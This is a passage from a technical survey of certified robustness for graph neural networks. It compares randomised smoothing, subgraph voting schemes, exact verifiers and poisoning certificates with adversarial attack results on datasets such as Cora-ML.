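A small example shows the error. Suppose the noise flips each node pair with probability 0.3 and the attacker can add one link. The base classifier predicts A when that link is absent and B when it is present, and the filter drops half of the votes for B based on an unrelated detail of the noisy graph. On the clean graph, A leads by 0.70 to 0.15, and the theorem certifies A against one addition. On the attacked graph, the link is present in 70% of copies, so B wins by 0.35 to 0.30 and the prediction changes.

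The figures with the filter are therefore not guaranteed, while those for SimAug alone are unaffected. One could repair the method by counting every dropped vote as a vote for an extra class, "abstain", and applying the ordinary certificate to all the votes. In the example, the repaired method would correctly leave A uncertified. It is unknown how much of the reported gain would remain.

The reported improvement is much larger against added links, but also harder to interpret. Lai and colleagues used $p_+=0.2$ and $p_-=0.6$. With this much noise, a noisy copy of Cora-ML has about 790,000 random links and 3,200 genuine ones. The original scheme's certified accuracy is 14.0% at every budget from 0 to 20, which is the pattern a model would show if it gave almost every node the same label regardless of the links. SimAug reaches 75.0% on the clean graph and 71.2% at 20 additions. The full method's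 headline gain of 409% is relative to the original scheme's failed baseline.

SimAug's results leave it unclear how much the method uses the links. Its certified accuracy is 70.9% on Citeseer and 80.0% on PubMed at every budget from 0 to 20. At these noise levels, a genuine link appears in a noisy copy with probability 0.4 and any other pair has a link with probability 0.2, so a copy contains little evidence about which links are real. If these two probabilities were equal, a copy would contain no such evidence, and the certificate would cover any number of changes.

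The repaired graph must then depend mostly on the features. Hou and colleagues tested a network that does not use links, and it scored 69.3% on Citeseer, close to SimAug's result. Such a network would be the natural baseline, but Lai and colleagues' tables of certified accuracy do not include one.

The same doubt applies to the test on T-Finance, a real network of financial transactions. With FAEAug, certified accuracy was 86.8% at every budget from 0 to 30 added links, while the original scheme's fell from 36.8% to 15.5%. The certificate is valid, but a fraud team would want to know whether the transaction links contributed anything to those predictions.

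### Costs and gaps in the guarantee

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. A bank that certifies the vote but then uses a single run of the GNN has no guarantee, so it has to use the vote for its predictions and repeat the sampling whenever the graph changes. Heavy noise makes this slow and memory-intensive. Lai and colleagues took 8 to 11 minutes to test each model on Cora-ML with $p_+=0.2$, and the original scheme ran out of memory on PubMed, where each copy would have had about 39 million random links.

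Training the GNN on noisy graphs reduces the loss of accuracy but does not remove it. Bojchevski and colleagues found that noise in Cora-ML's features reduced accuracy only slightly and sometimes improved it, much like the random masking that is common in training. Accuracy fell as the probabilities of noise in the links rose.

The proof uses only the vote share, so it also has to cover base classifiers that no one would train. Bojchevski and colleagues note that it leaves out useful facts about the real model, such as that neighbouring nodes tend to receive similar predictions.

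Some certified results also come from models that saw the test nodes during training, as in Bojchevski and colleagues' experiments. The certificates are still valid, but the set-up has the flaw that Gosch and colleagues described for evasion tests. For that reason, Scholten and colleagues kept the test nodes out of training in their main message-interception experiments.

All these certificates apply only to evasion attacks. The argument compares one fixed base classifier's votes on two graphs, whereas a poisoning attack changes the training data and so produces a different base classifier. The votes of a model trained on clean data don't show how the poisoned model will vote. Extending the argument to poisoning would mean randomising the training graph and training a new model for every vote, which would take far more computation. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure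 Poisoning* (2026) addresses certification against poisoning.

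## Certificates from voting, bounds and exact verification

Randomised smoothing estimates its vote from a sample, so its certificates hold only at a stated confidence level. Other certificates need no sampling. Some come from a vote over fixed pieces of the graph, and others from analysing the network's calculations to find how far link changes can move its scores.

### Voting over pieces of a graph

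*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides a graph's links into $T$ groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns text into a random-looking number. For each link, it joins the identifiers of the two nodes, hashes the result and takes the remainder after division by $T$ as the group number. Each group of links, together with all the nodes and their features, forms one subgraph. The same GNN classifies every subgraph, and the class with the most votes becomes the final prediction.

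The hash of a link depends only on the two nodes it joins, so adding or deleting a link changes only one subgraph and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two votes.

Suppose 20 subgraphs vote for "fraudulent" and 9 for "honest".

| Links changed | Fewest votes for "fraudulent" | Most votes for "honest" |
|---|---|---|
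| 0 | 20 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 14 |
| 6 | 14 | 15 |

The prediction stays the same under any five changes. Six changes could alter it, but only if the attacker finds six links that fall in six different subgraphs and change the GNN's answer in each. Xia and colleagues proved that the vote counts alone cannot support a larger guarantee.

With $n_a$ votes for the winner $a$ and $n_b$ for the runner-up $b$, the largest certified number of changes is

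$$M = \left\lfloor\frac{n_a-n_b-\mathbb 1[a>b]}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

The term $\mathbb 1[a>b]$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. This version of the formula appears in *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025). The formula printed in the GNNCert paper certifies one change too many in some cases, and would certify six changes in the example if ties went to the winner.

Even a unanimous vote certifies no more than $T/2$ changes. A larger $T$ raises that limit but leaves fewer links in each subgraph, so the GNN has less information for each prediction. Xia and colleagues used 30 subgraphs and also trained the GNN on subgraphs, which improved the certificates. The guarantee also assumes that node identifiers stay fixed, because renumbering the nodes would move links between subgraphs.

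GNNCert classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, and covers evasion attacks. Xia and colleagues compared it with three smoothing methods on eight datasets and found that it had higher certified accuracy in most cases. On MUTAG, a set of molecules, testing took 8 seconds with GNNCert and 25 to 48 seconds with the smoothing methods, which used 1,000 noisy copies per graph.

GNNCert can cover changed features by hashing the nodes into groups and blanking out the features of all nodes outside one group. It covers links and features together by combining every group of links with every group of features. With 30 groups of each, there are 900 subgraphs, but one changed link now affects 30 of them. The certificate can therefore still cover at most 15 changed links, and each subgraph lacks most of the graph's features as well as most of its links.

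### Hijacked and fake accounts

Li and Wang extended the vote to classifying single nodes and to attackers who add, delete or rewrite nodes. They kept GNNCert's division of the links and used the fact that, in message passing, a node without links cannot influence any other node. A fake account with $k$ links has links in at most $k$ subgraphs, so it can change at most $k$ votes on another node. The same holds for an existing account whose features the attacker rewrites.

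This is weak protection against an account with hundreds of links. Li and Wang's alternative replaces each link with two directed ones and puts all of a node's outgoing links in the same subgraph. A hijacked account can then send messages in only one subgraph, so it can change only one vote, however many links the attacker gives it.

Changing a link between $u$ and $v$ now alters two subgraphs, one holding $u$'s outgoing links and one holding $v$'s. In $u$'s subgraph, $v$ has no outgoing links, so the change affects only $v$. Similarly, in $v$'s subgraph it affects only $u$. At most one vote therefore changes for any one target. If the hash puts $u$ and $v$ in the same group, the change alters only one subgraph.

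The theorems in AGNNCert allow the attacker to change the target node's own features, but they should exclude this case. Every subgraph contains those features, so changing them can change all the votes. The guarantee therefore does not cover a fraudster who edits the profile being classified, although Li and Wang give fake users who modify their profiles as a motivating example.

They report certified accuracy of about 70% for node classification at 200 changes, and about 60% for graph classification at 10. Certifying 200 changes requires at least 400 subgraphs. The average node in their version of Cora-ML has 5.6 links, so it has links in at most six of 400 subgraphs, and the GNN has to classify it from its own features in the other 394. Hou and colleagues' network without links did about as well on Cora-ML, so most of the certified accuracy on sparse graphs probably comes from the features.

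Links can contribute more where nodes have many of them. Li and Wang also tested the method on a network of 2.4 million Amazon products with about 50 links per node. With 80 subgraphs, accuracy was 68%, compared with 72% for the undefended model. Testing took 107 seconds instead of 1.1, and each training round took 287 seconds instead of 3.2. On Cora-ML, testing took about 7 seconds, while a smoothing method for fake accounts took 1,658 seconds.

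Repairing the subgraphs first can recover some accuracy. Lai and colleagues report that AuditVotes, which does this, raised GNNCert's clean accuracy on Cora-ML by 12.7% and its certified accuracy by 13.9%.

### Voting against poisoning

Voting can also cover changes made before training if the voters are separately trained models. In *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) divide the training graph as in AGNNCert and train one classifier on each subgraph. A poisoned link enters the training data of only one classifier, so the others stay exactly the same if training is repeatable. Their method, PGNNCert, then counts the classifiers' votes using the same arithmetic as before.

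When links are grouped by their sending node, a changed link can do more damage here. A changed link between $u$ and $v$ still affects $v$ in one subgraph and $u$ in another, and if both nodes are labelled, both classifiers train on altered data. Each changed link therefore counts twice in node classification, while an injected node still counts once.

| Scheme | Attack | Votes lost per changed link | Votes lost per fake node with $k$ links |
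|---|---|---|---|
| GNNCert, links divided | Evasion | 1 | Not covered |
| AGNNCert, links divided | Evasion | 1 | $k$ |
| AGNNCert, grouped by sender | Evasion | 1 | 1 |
| PGNNCert, links divided | Poisoning | 1 | $k$ |
| PGNNCert, grouped by sender | Poisoning | 2 for nodes, 1 for whole graphs | 1 |

With 60 subgraphs grouped by sender, PGNNCert had a certified accuracy of 58.8% on Cora-ML at a perturbation size of 25. This guarantee covers 25 injected nodes but only 12 changed links. When Metattack made 40 changes, more than the certificate covers, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 66.1%. A small loss is expected because the average target has links in at most six of the 60 subgraphs.

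Li and colleagues compared PGNNCert with bagging on classifying whole graphs. Bagging is an earlier method that trains each voter on a random sample of the training data. The table shows certified accuracy on two protein datasets when the attacker changes links in the training graphs.

| Dataset | Method | No changes | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | Bagging | 75.6% | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |
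| PROTEINS | PGNNCert, links divided | 74.4% | 51.8% | 26.0% | 0% |
| DD | Bagging | 78.5% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DD | PGNNCert, links divided | 79.2% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.3% |

These budgets apply to the whole training set, which holds over 500 graphs in each case, so an attacker who altered one link in every tenth protein graph would far exceed them. PGNNCert also does not cover changed labels, because all the classifiers train on the same labels. Changes to the features of labelled nodes pose the same problem, although the theorem does not exclude them.

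The same idea can protect explanations, the sets of links that a tool identifies as the reason for a prediction. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) guarantees on one artificial dataset that at least two of five true explanatory links remain in the explanation after an average of 6.2 changes to the graph.

### Bounding the network's output

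Voting schemes treat the GNN as a black box and certify the vote instead of the network. A certificate can also start from the trained weights. For a node $v$ with predicted class $y$, the quantity of interest is the smallest lead over a rival class $c$ on any graph the attacker can reach:

$$m_c = \min_{\hat G\in\mathcal B(G)}\ \big[f_y(\hat G)_v - f_c(\hat G)_v\big].$$

Here $f_y$ and $f_c$ are the network's scores for the two classes, and $\mathcal B(G)$ is the set of graphs within the budget. If $m_c$ is positive for every rival, the prediction cannot change.

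Finding this minimum is hard because links are either present or absent and the network is nonlinear. A relaxation makes the problem tractable by enlarging the set of allowed graphs, for instance by permitting half a link. The minimum over this larger set is at most $m_c$, so if the relaxed minimum is positive, $m_c$ is too. If the relaxed minimum is negative, the certificate fails, but the graph that makes it negative may be one that no attacker could build.

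Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, chose a kind of model for which the relaxation is sometimes unnecessary. It computes class scores $H$ from each node's features alone, then averages them with weights from personalised PageRank. The weight $\pi_v(u)$ is the share of time that a random walker spends at node $u$ if it keeps returning to $v$. The lead is then a simple weighted sum:

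$$\sum_u \pi_v(u)\,\big(H_{u,y}-H_{u,c}\big).$$

Link changes affect only the walker's route. The attacker wants the walker to spend as much time as possible at nodes that favour the rival class. This is a Markov decision process, a standard problem in which one chooses an action in each state to maximise a long-run reward. Here the states are nodes, the actions are choices of links, and the reward is the rival's lead at the node visited.

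When each node has its own budget, the choice at one node does not restrict the choices elsewhere, and a standard algorithm finds the worst graph exactly. Under a global budget, which all nodes share, the choices affect each other and the problem contains products of unknown quantities. Bojchevski and Günnemann replace each product with a new variable constrained only by linear inequalities. These variables can take combinations of values that no real graph would produce, so the bound can be too low. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* that the guarantees are looser under a global budget.

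A GCN does not fit this scheme because it applies a nonlinear function between rounds of message passing. *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) certifies GCNs against deleted links but not added ones. The method relaxes the graph by letting the entries of the normalised adjacency matrix vary continuously, and also relaxes the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

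The looseness comes from the ReLU step. Suppose the input to one hidden unit can lie anywhere between −1 and 3. The relaxation allows any output between the true function and the straight line joining its end points. For an input of 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows up to 0.75. A larger budget widens the range of inputs and therefore increases the error. A network has many such units, and their errors can all favour the attacker.

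After both relaxations, the problem still contains products of unknown links and unknown representations. Zügner and Günnemann bound it by repeatedly splitting the range of the unknowns into smaller parts. This method certified up to twice as many nodes as a plain linear relaxation.

### Exact verification

Splitting into cases can also determine exactly whether a prediction is safe. Suppose one uncertain link, if present, brings a message of 3 to each of two hidden units, $p$ and $q$, and the predicted class leads by $1+p-q$. Bounding the units separately puts each between 0 and 3, so the lead is between −2 and 4, which is inconclusive. But both units receive the same message, so the lead is 1 + 3 − 3 = 1 with the link and 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 without it. Since the lead is positive in both cases, the prediction is provably safe.

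*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents a tool called RobLight. It marks as unknown every link that the attacker may change, then computes lower and upper bounds on the scores. RobLight stops searching a branch if the bounds prove the node safe or if the graph under consideration already changes the prediction. Otherwise it fixes one unknown link as present or absent and examines both cases. It starts with links close to the target, which usually affect the bounds most.

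With $k$ unknown links, there can be $2^k$ cases to check. Lu and colleagues show that deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-complete even for a fixed GNN, so no known method is fast on every input. Good bounds make the search practical by ruling out most branches early.

Hojny and colleagues instead give the problem to a general solver for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each possible link becomes a variable $A_{uv}$ that is 0 or 1. The message along the link is $z = A_{uv}x$, where $x$ is a number from the sender's representation with known limits $l\le x\le u$. Four linear constraints reproduce this product exactly:

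$$l A_{uv}\le z\le uA_{uv}, \qquad x-u(1-A_{uv})\ \le\ z\ \le\ x-l(1-A_{uv}).$$

If $A_{uv}=1$, the second pair forces $z=x$. If $A_{uv}=0$, the first pair forces $z=0$. Another 0-or-1 variable encodes each ReLU similarly. The problem is then equivalent to the original, so the final answer involves no relaxation.

The limits $l$ and $u$ greatly affect the solver's speed because it uses them to rule out cases. Hojny and colleagues tighten them by accounting for the attacker's budget. In their six-node example, a node's value could lie between −9 and 9 if the attacker could change every link, but a budget of three changes raises the lower limit to −4.

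*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, a verifier that handles GNNs that sum their neighbours' messages and adds support for those that take the mean or maximum. GNNev also encodes the network incrementally, starting with the last layer and using only bounds for the earlier ones. If no attack exists even in this simplified problem, the node is safe and the solver can stop. Otherwise, GNNev encodes the preceding layer too and tries again. Stopping early saves work because the number of nodes involved usually grows quickly with each added layer.

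The table shows GNNev's results for three-layer GNNs that sum their messages, when the attacker can only delete links. Each cell gives the number of cases proved robust, then the number of cases solved within five minutes each. Cora and CiteSeer are single graphs, with one case per node. MUTAG contains 188 small graphs averaging 18 nodes, and ENZYMES contains 600 averaging 33 nodes, with one case per graph.

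| Dataset | 1 deletion | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (2,708) | 2,544 / 2,708 | 2,404 / 2,708 | 2,259 / 2,708 | 2,251 / 2,708 | 2,251 / 2,708 |
| CiteSeer (3,312) | 3,160 / 3,312 | 3,081 / 3,312 | 3,010 / 3,308 | 2,990 / 3,308 | 2,980 / 3,295 |
| MUTAG (188) | 6 / 188 | 6 / 185 | 4 / 148 | 0 / 136 | 0 / 136 |
| ENZYMES (600) | 582 / 600 | 399 / 495 | 43 / 152 | 9 / 210 | 2 / 544 |

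On Cora, the average time per node was 5 to 8 seconds at every budget. The number of robust nodes barely falls after five deletions, presumably because most nodes have few links to delete. The small graphs are harder, since classifying a whole graph involves all its nodes in every layer. ENZYMES is hardest at intermediate budgets. With 50 deletions, almost every graph can be attacked successfully, and the solver finds an attack quickly.

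The counts for Cora, CiteSeer and ENZYMES overstate robustness. To compare GNNev with Hojny and colleagues' verifier, Liu and colleagues used the latter's weaker test, which checks only that the predicted class still scores higher than the next class in the numbering. Cora has seven classes, so the prediction for a node counted as robust could still change to one of the other five.

Liu and colleagues also ran a full test against every rival on two fraud datasets, Amazon with 11,944 nodes and Yelp with 45,954. From each, they sampled 1,000 correctly classified nodes that had at most 200 nodes within three links. The computation depends more on the size of that neighbourhood than on the size of the whole graph, so the results do not show that the method can handle an account with thousands of contacts.

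Added links remain the main obstacle. Hojny and colleagues left them out for node classification because the search space was too large. Liu and colleagues allowed only one randomly chosen new link into each node, and under that limit GNNev solved every case on Cora, Amazon and Yelp at budgets of up to ten. But a node in Cora has about 2,700 possible new neighbours, and a proof for one of them does not cover the rest. Attacks on undefended models mostly add links, so these results leave out the most important part of the threat.

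Within its threat model, an exact verifier has two advantages over voting. It certifies the network that the defender uses, so accuracy does not drop, and when a prediction is not robust, it produces an attack that changes it. On Amazon, GNNev found that changing only the length of a username, within a range of 1 to 10, could change the prediction for 29.1% of the sampled nodes in a GNN that averages its messages.

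Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight is faster than GNNev. But RobLight handles only link changes and cannot output a proof that a separate program could check.

### Many predictions on one attacked graph

All the certificates above cover one prediction at a time. Adding up their results assumes that the attacker can build a different graph for each target, but in a global attack all the predictions come from the same altered graph. Changes that cause an error on one node may not affect the prediction for another.

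Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, bounded how many predictions can change at once. A two-layer GNN's prediction for a node uses only information within two links of that node, called its receptive field. To change that prediction, an attacker must make more changes inside the field than the node's own certificate allows.

Suppose each of 100 nodes is certified against two edge changes, and the attacker can make ten in total. No node is individually certified against all ten. But altering a node's prediction takes at least three changes in its receptive field. If each change lies in at most five of the 100 receptive fields, the fields contain at most 50 changes when added together, enough to alter at most 16 predictions. At least 84 therefore stay the same.

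Receptive fields overlap unevenly in a real graph, so Schuchardt and colleagues write the attacker's best allocation as a mixed-integer program and relax it to a linear one. The relaxation may overestimate the attacker's strength but never underestimates it. On Citeseer, the collective certificate raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351. This gain depends on each prediction using only a small part of the graph, so it would shrink in a dense graph where most nodes are within two links of each other. New links also complicate the argument because, unlike deletions and feature changes, they can enlarge a node's receptive field.

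### Poisoning certificates from the neural tangent kernel

Certifying a single GNN against poisoning requires knowing how every permitted change to the data would alter the trained model. This is the same two-level problem that Metattack addresses, and no formula gives the result of training an ordinary network.

There is one for extremely wide networks. As the hidden layers grow, training behaves more and more like a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new node with each labelled one:

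$$f(v) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(v,i).$$

Here $y_i$ is the label (1 or −1) of training node $i$, $\alpha_i$ is a weight set by training, and $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity that depends on the network's design, the features and the links. With a suitable training loss, a set of equations and inequalities determines $\alpha_i$. Writing these as constraints of a mixed-integer program makes it possible to search over poisoned datasets without training a model on each.

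Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, use this to cover changed node features. These changes alter the kernel, so the method uses lower and upper bounds on the kernel's entries and can fail to certify nodes that are safe. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), by Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, covers changed labels. The kernel stays fixed because it does not depend on labels, and the certificate can be exact for the infinitely wide network.

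Neither certificate covers changed links. Both are also derived for infinitely wide networks, so for a network of ordinary size the guarantee is approximate, and its accuracy depends on the width of the layers. PGNNCert's vote gives a guarantee against poisoned links at any width, but on sparse graphs most of its voting classifiers receive none of the target's links.

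## Tested and certified robustness compared

Attack tests and certificates rarely cover the same model and the same attacker. The table lists the main differences. Accuracies and times are for Cora-ML, except the exact verification time, which is for Cora.

| | Attack tests | Randomised smoothing | Voting over subgraphs | Exact verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | No attack tried so far does more damage | The vote cannot change, at a stated confidence level | The vote cannot change | The prediction cannot change |
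| Attacker | Whatever the testers ran, including attacks that change hundreds of links | Anyone who changes at most a stated number of links after training | The same, and PGNNCert also covers changes before training | The same, but mostly for deletions only |
| Model covered | The defended model | A vote over thousands of noisy copies | A vote over fixed subgraphs | The trained network |
| Clean accuracy | 84.0% (RUNG) | 78.1% with deletion noise, 14.0% with heavy addition noise | 68.3% (GNNCert) | Same as the network's |
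| Time to classify | One run of the model | 21 seconds to 10 minutes for the test set | 0.02 seconds for the test set | 5 to 8 seconds per node |
| Largest graph | 111 million nodes | Mostly up to 19,717 nodes | 2.4 million nodes | 45,954 nodes |

The smoothing and voting figures for Cora-ML come from Lai and colleagues and are for models without their SimAug repair step.

Defences without certificates can also be slow. On Cora-ML, Geisler and colleagues measured 5 milliseconds per round of training for a GCN, 19 for Jaccard-GCN, 119 for SVD-GCN and 211 for their best Soft Medoid model. But the defender spends most of that time only once, during training, whereas a smoothed model needs repeated sampling for each new prediction.

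Voting is the only certified approach with results on a graph of millions of nodes. On the Amazon product network, Lai and colleagues report that AGNNCert with 100 subgraphs had 84.2% accuracy on the clean graph and 83.0% certified accuracy at 30 changed links. Training took 56 minutes and testing took two and a half. Li and Wang had reported 68% accuracy on that network with 80 subgraphs. Lai and colleagues say they used the same settings, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

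### Cora-ML side by side

Cora-ML is the graph with the most figures for both tested and certified robustness. The tested figures come from Hou and colleagues' adaptive attacks, and the certified figures come from Lai and colleagues. The closest match between their budgets is an attack that may change as many edges as the target node has (5.7 on average) and a certificate that covers five changes.

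| Model | Evidence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at this budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | None needed | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| GCN | Adaptive attack | 82.7% | at most 2.7% |
| RUNG | Adaptive attack | 84.0% | at most 70.7% |
| Smoothed GCN | Certificate, 5 deletions | 78.1% | at least 65.1% |
| Smoothed GCN with SimAug | Certificate, 5 deletions | 79.3% | at least 70.4% |
| Smoothed GCN with SimAug | Certificate, 5 additions | 75.0% | at least 72.7% |
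| GNNCert | Certificate, any 5 changes | 68.3% | at least 67.3% |
| GNNCert with SimAug | Certificate, any 5 changes | 77.0% | at least 76.5% |

In the last row, the accuracy that GNNCert with SimAug guarantees is higher than the accuracy RUNG kept under attack. The two figures aren't directly comparable, so this doesn't show that certificates are better.

The attack budgets match only on average. Hou and colleagues' attacker can change as many links of a node as the node has, while the certificates cover five changes for every node. The certificates therefore set a much harder test for a node with one link and a much easier one for a node with 40. The test nodes also differ. Lai and colleagues trained on 50 labelled nodes per class, kept the test nodes out of the training graph and tested on a fifth of each class. Hou and colleagues used other splits and measured accuracy only on the nodes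 they attacked.

Lai and colleagues used more labelled nodes, so a network without links might score well above 72.6% in their tests. Much of the 76.5% may therefore come from the features, as with the other SimAug results.

For global attacks, tested and certified robustness cannot be compared. Mujkanovic and colleagues' evasion attacks at a 5% budget change 399 of Cora-ML's 7,981 links. In Lai and colleagues' settings, the largest certifiable budgets were only 10 changes for GNNCert, 30 deletions for smoothing with deletion noise and 48 additions for smoothing with heavy addition noise. Collective certificates are designed for a shared budget, but the published gains are for changed features rather than changed links.

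A fair comparison would run an adaptive attack and a certificate on the same model, nodes and budget. Lai and colleagues came closest to this when they attacked their smoothed models with Nettack and with Wu and colleagues' gradient attack. On Cora-ML, the gradient attack with five changes per target lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 40.0% for a plain GCN and from 96.7% to 93.3% for the smoothed GCN with SimAug. On Citeseer, the smoothed model's accuracy stayed at 83.3% under Nettack.

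These tests used only 30 target nodes, so each node changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. The noise differed from the noise used for the certified results, and neither attack was designed to defeat smoothing. The original smoothing scheme, without repair, also kept the same accuracy on Citeseer under every attack, but that accuracy was 16.7%.

### The interval between the two bounds

The interval between a model's accuracy in an attack test, $a_{\text{attack}}$, and its certified accuracy, $a_{\text{cert}}$, has two parts. With $a^*$ the accuracy against the best possible attack within the budget, they are:

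$$a_{\text{attack}} - a_{\text{cert}} = \underbrace{(a_{\text{attack}} - a^*)}_{\text{weakness of the attack}} + \underbrace{(a^* - a_{\text{cert}})}_{\text{looseness of the proof}}.$$

Only the total is visible, so a wide interval does not show whether the attack or the proof is at fault.

The gap between tested and certified robustness can shrink without any change to the model, through either a stronger attack or a tighter certificate. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with a budget of 5% of the test nodes' links. Accuracy was 66.5% under PR-BCD and 53.0% under their evolutionary attack, EvA, so at least 13.5 points of the apparent robustness under PR-BCD came from the weakness of that attack. Zügner and Günnemann's tighter bounds certified more nodes than looser bounds did on the same GCNs.

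The gap between tested and certified robustness can be wide even for a single link. Ngo and colleagues' best evasion attack with one change made a GCN misclassify 32% of the Cora nodes it had classified correctly, so 68% withstood it. In Geisler and colleagues' tests on Cora-ML, about 26% of the nodes that a smoothed GCN classified correctly were certified against one added link. The true share of robust nodes could be anywhere between 26% and 68%.

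Even that statement is too strong, because the attack was on a GCN, while the certificate is for a vote over a network's predictions on randomly changed graphs, and the vote can be more robust than the network itself. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge this but still use the certificates to compare architectures, arguing that only a network that tolerates small random changes can produce a vote with strong certificates. The certificate is therefore useful evidence about the network's robustness, but not a guarantee of it.

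For a few models, the interval between tested and certified accuracy is zero. This happens whenever an exact verifier finishes its search, and also when certified accuracy equals clean accuracy, as with Lai and colleagues' smoothed GCN with SimAug against added links on Citeseer. The interval is also zero for a network that ignores the links, so a narrow interval does not by itself show that a defence is good.

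### Certificates for Soft Medoid models

In their 2020 paper, Geisler and colleagues applied the same smoothing certificate to several architectures and defences. They drew 10,000 noisy graphs per model, with a 5% chance of error, and summarised the results by adding up the certified accuracy over all budgets:

$$\mathrm{AC} = \sum_{r_a,\,r_d} R(r_a,r_d) - R(0,0).$$

Here $R(r_a,r_d)$ is the certified accuracy against $r_a$ added and $r_d$ deleted links. Subtracting $R(0,0)$ removes the smoothed model's clean accuracy from the total.

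For additions, this score equals the certified accuracy against one added link. The noise added each missing link with probability 0.001 and deleted none, so certifying a prediction against one added link requires a vote share above 99.95%. Certifying against two would require a share so close to 100% that 10,000 samples could never establish it.

Because the graph has 2,810 nodes, the noise adds about three random links to each node. To pass the test, the model must still give the same answer in almost every noisy copy, which is difficult for a node with only one or two genuine links.

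The next table shows these certificates alongside results for two transfer attacks from the same paper. It also includes the scores Mujkanovic and colleagues obtained two years later with adaptive evasion attacks. All results are for Cora-ML. The last row shows the most robust Soft Medoid model (temperature 0.2), but its adaptive score is for the closely related Soft Median.

| Model | Targets that withstood Nettack | Accuracy, Metattack on 10% of links | Certified against one added link | Adaptive score (2022) |
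|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 18% | 55.5% | 21% | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 26% | 58.4% | 1% | 0.18 |
| SVD-GCN | 64% | 69.9% | 8% | 0.02 |
| RGCN | 35% | 59.1% | 12% | 0.22 |
| Soft Medoid | 62% | 64.1% | 66% | 0.29 |

SVD-GCN looks like the best defence in the first two columns and is among the worst in the other two. Certificates had already ranked all three older defences below the undefended GCN in 2020, before anyone built the attacks that broke those defences. This was possible because a certificate does not depend on which links an attack tends to change. The certificates predicted the adaptive results much better than the transfer attacks did, but not perfectly, since RGCN did slightly better than the GCN under adaptive attack. The sample is also small, with five models, and the two studies used different settings.

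Jaccard-GCN's 1% is surprising because its filter is designed to remove adversarial edges. A likely reason is that the filter also deletes genuine edges, so a random edge that survives it carries more weight.

The Soft Medoid's advantage came from combining it with graph diffusion, which replaces each node's links with weighted links to as many as 64 nodes that a random walker starting there would often visit. With diffusion alone, 20% of nodes were certified against one added link, about the same as for the GCN. With the Soft Medoid but without diffusion, 21% were certified, but that version used a temperature of 50, at which the Soft Medoid is close to an ordinary average.

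Diffusion and the Soft Medoid are both important for protecting nodes with few links. An attacker can outnumber such a node's genuine links by adding only a few hostile ones. Diffusion gives the node more neighbours, which allows the Soft Medoid to discount the unusual ones. Among nodes with at most two links, the combined model certified about half against added links, while the GCN, diffusion alone and the other defences certified almost none. Attackers can misclassify these nodes with the fewest changes, so this result matters more than the overall average suggests.

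Lower temperatures gave stronger certificates but lower accuracy. At a temperature of 1, the model certified 52% of nodes against one added link and matched the GCN's clean accuracy of 82.3%. At 0.2, it certified 66% of nodes, but its clean accuracy fell to 77.0%. The Soft Median largely removed this trade-off. In 2021, Geisler and colleagues reported that it also certified 66% of nodes, with 83.3% clean accuracy. On Citeseer, it certified 57%, compared with 11% for the GCN, and was again slightly more accurate.

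Deletions left much less room for improvement. The GCN's accumulated score was 4.4 and the best Soft Medoid model's was 4.9, which fits the finding that added links do more damage than deleted ones.

For changed features, the GCN did better, with an accumulated score of 5.7 against 2.9 for the most robust Soft Medoid model. Geisler and colleagues saw a similar pattern in other architectures. Normalising the Soft Medoid differently raised its feature score to 7.2 but lowered its combined score for added and deleted links to 1.1, below the GCN's 1.8. Link certificates alone are therefore not enough for choosing a model when a defender expects fake or hijacked accounts, which bring their own features.

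### Certifying a model that prunes its own input

A pruning defence has two stages, a filter $P$ that cleans the graph and a classifier $f$ that uses the result. It is tempting to prune the graph, certify $f$ on what remains and report that certificate. But it covers changes to the pruned graph, and the attacker changes the original one. What matters is how many changes in the pruned graph a single change to the original can cause. If that number is at most $L$, a certificate for $c$ changes to the pruned graph covers

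$$\left\lfloor \frac{c}{L} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the original.

For the Jaccard filter, $L$ is 1 as long as the features stay fixed. The filter keeps or removes a link based only on the features of the two nodes it connects, so adding one link cannot change whether the filter keeps another.

A filter that keeps a fixed number of links is harder to certify. Suppose it keeps a node's three most similar neighbours, and the node has four neighbours with similarities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If an attacker adds a neighbour with similarity 0.6, the filter keeps the new link and drops the genuine one with similarity 0.5. One change to the original graph has then caused two changes to the pruned graph, so $L=2$, and a certificate for four changes to the pruned graph covers only two changes to the original.

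For filters that use the whole graph, $L$ can be very large. One added link alters the singular vectors that SVD-GCN uses, which changes many entries of the compressed matrix. Pro-GNN relearns every link together with the classifier. The attacker then influences which links the defence removes, and may be able to make it remove genuine ones.

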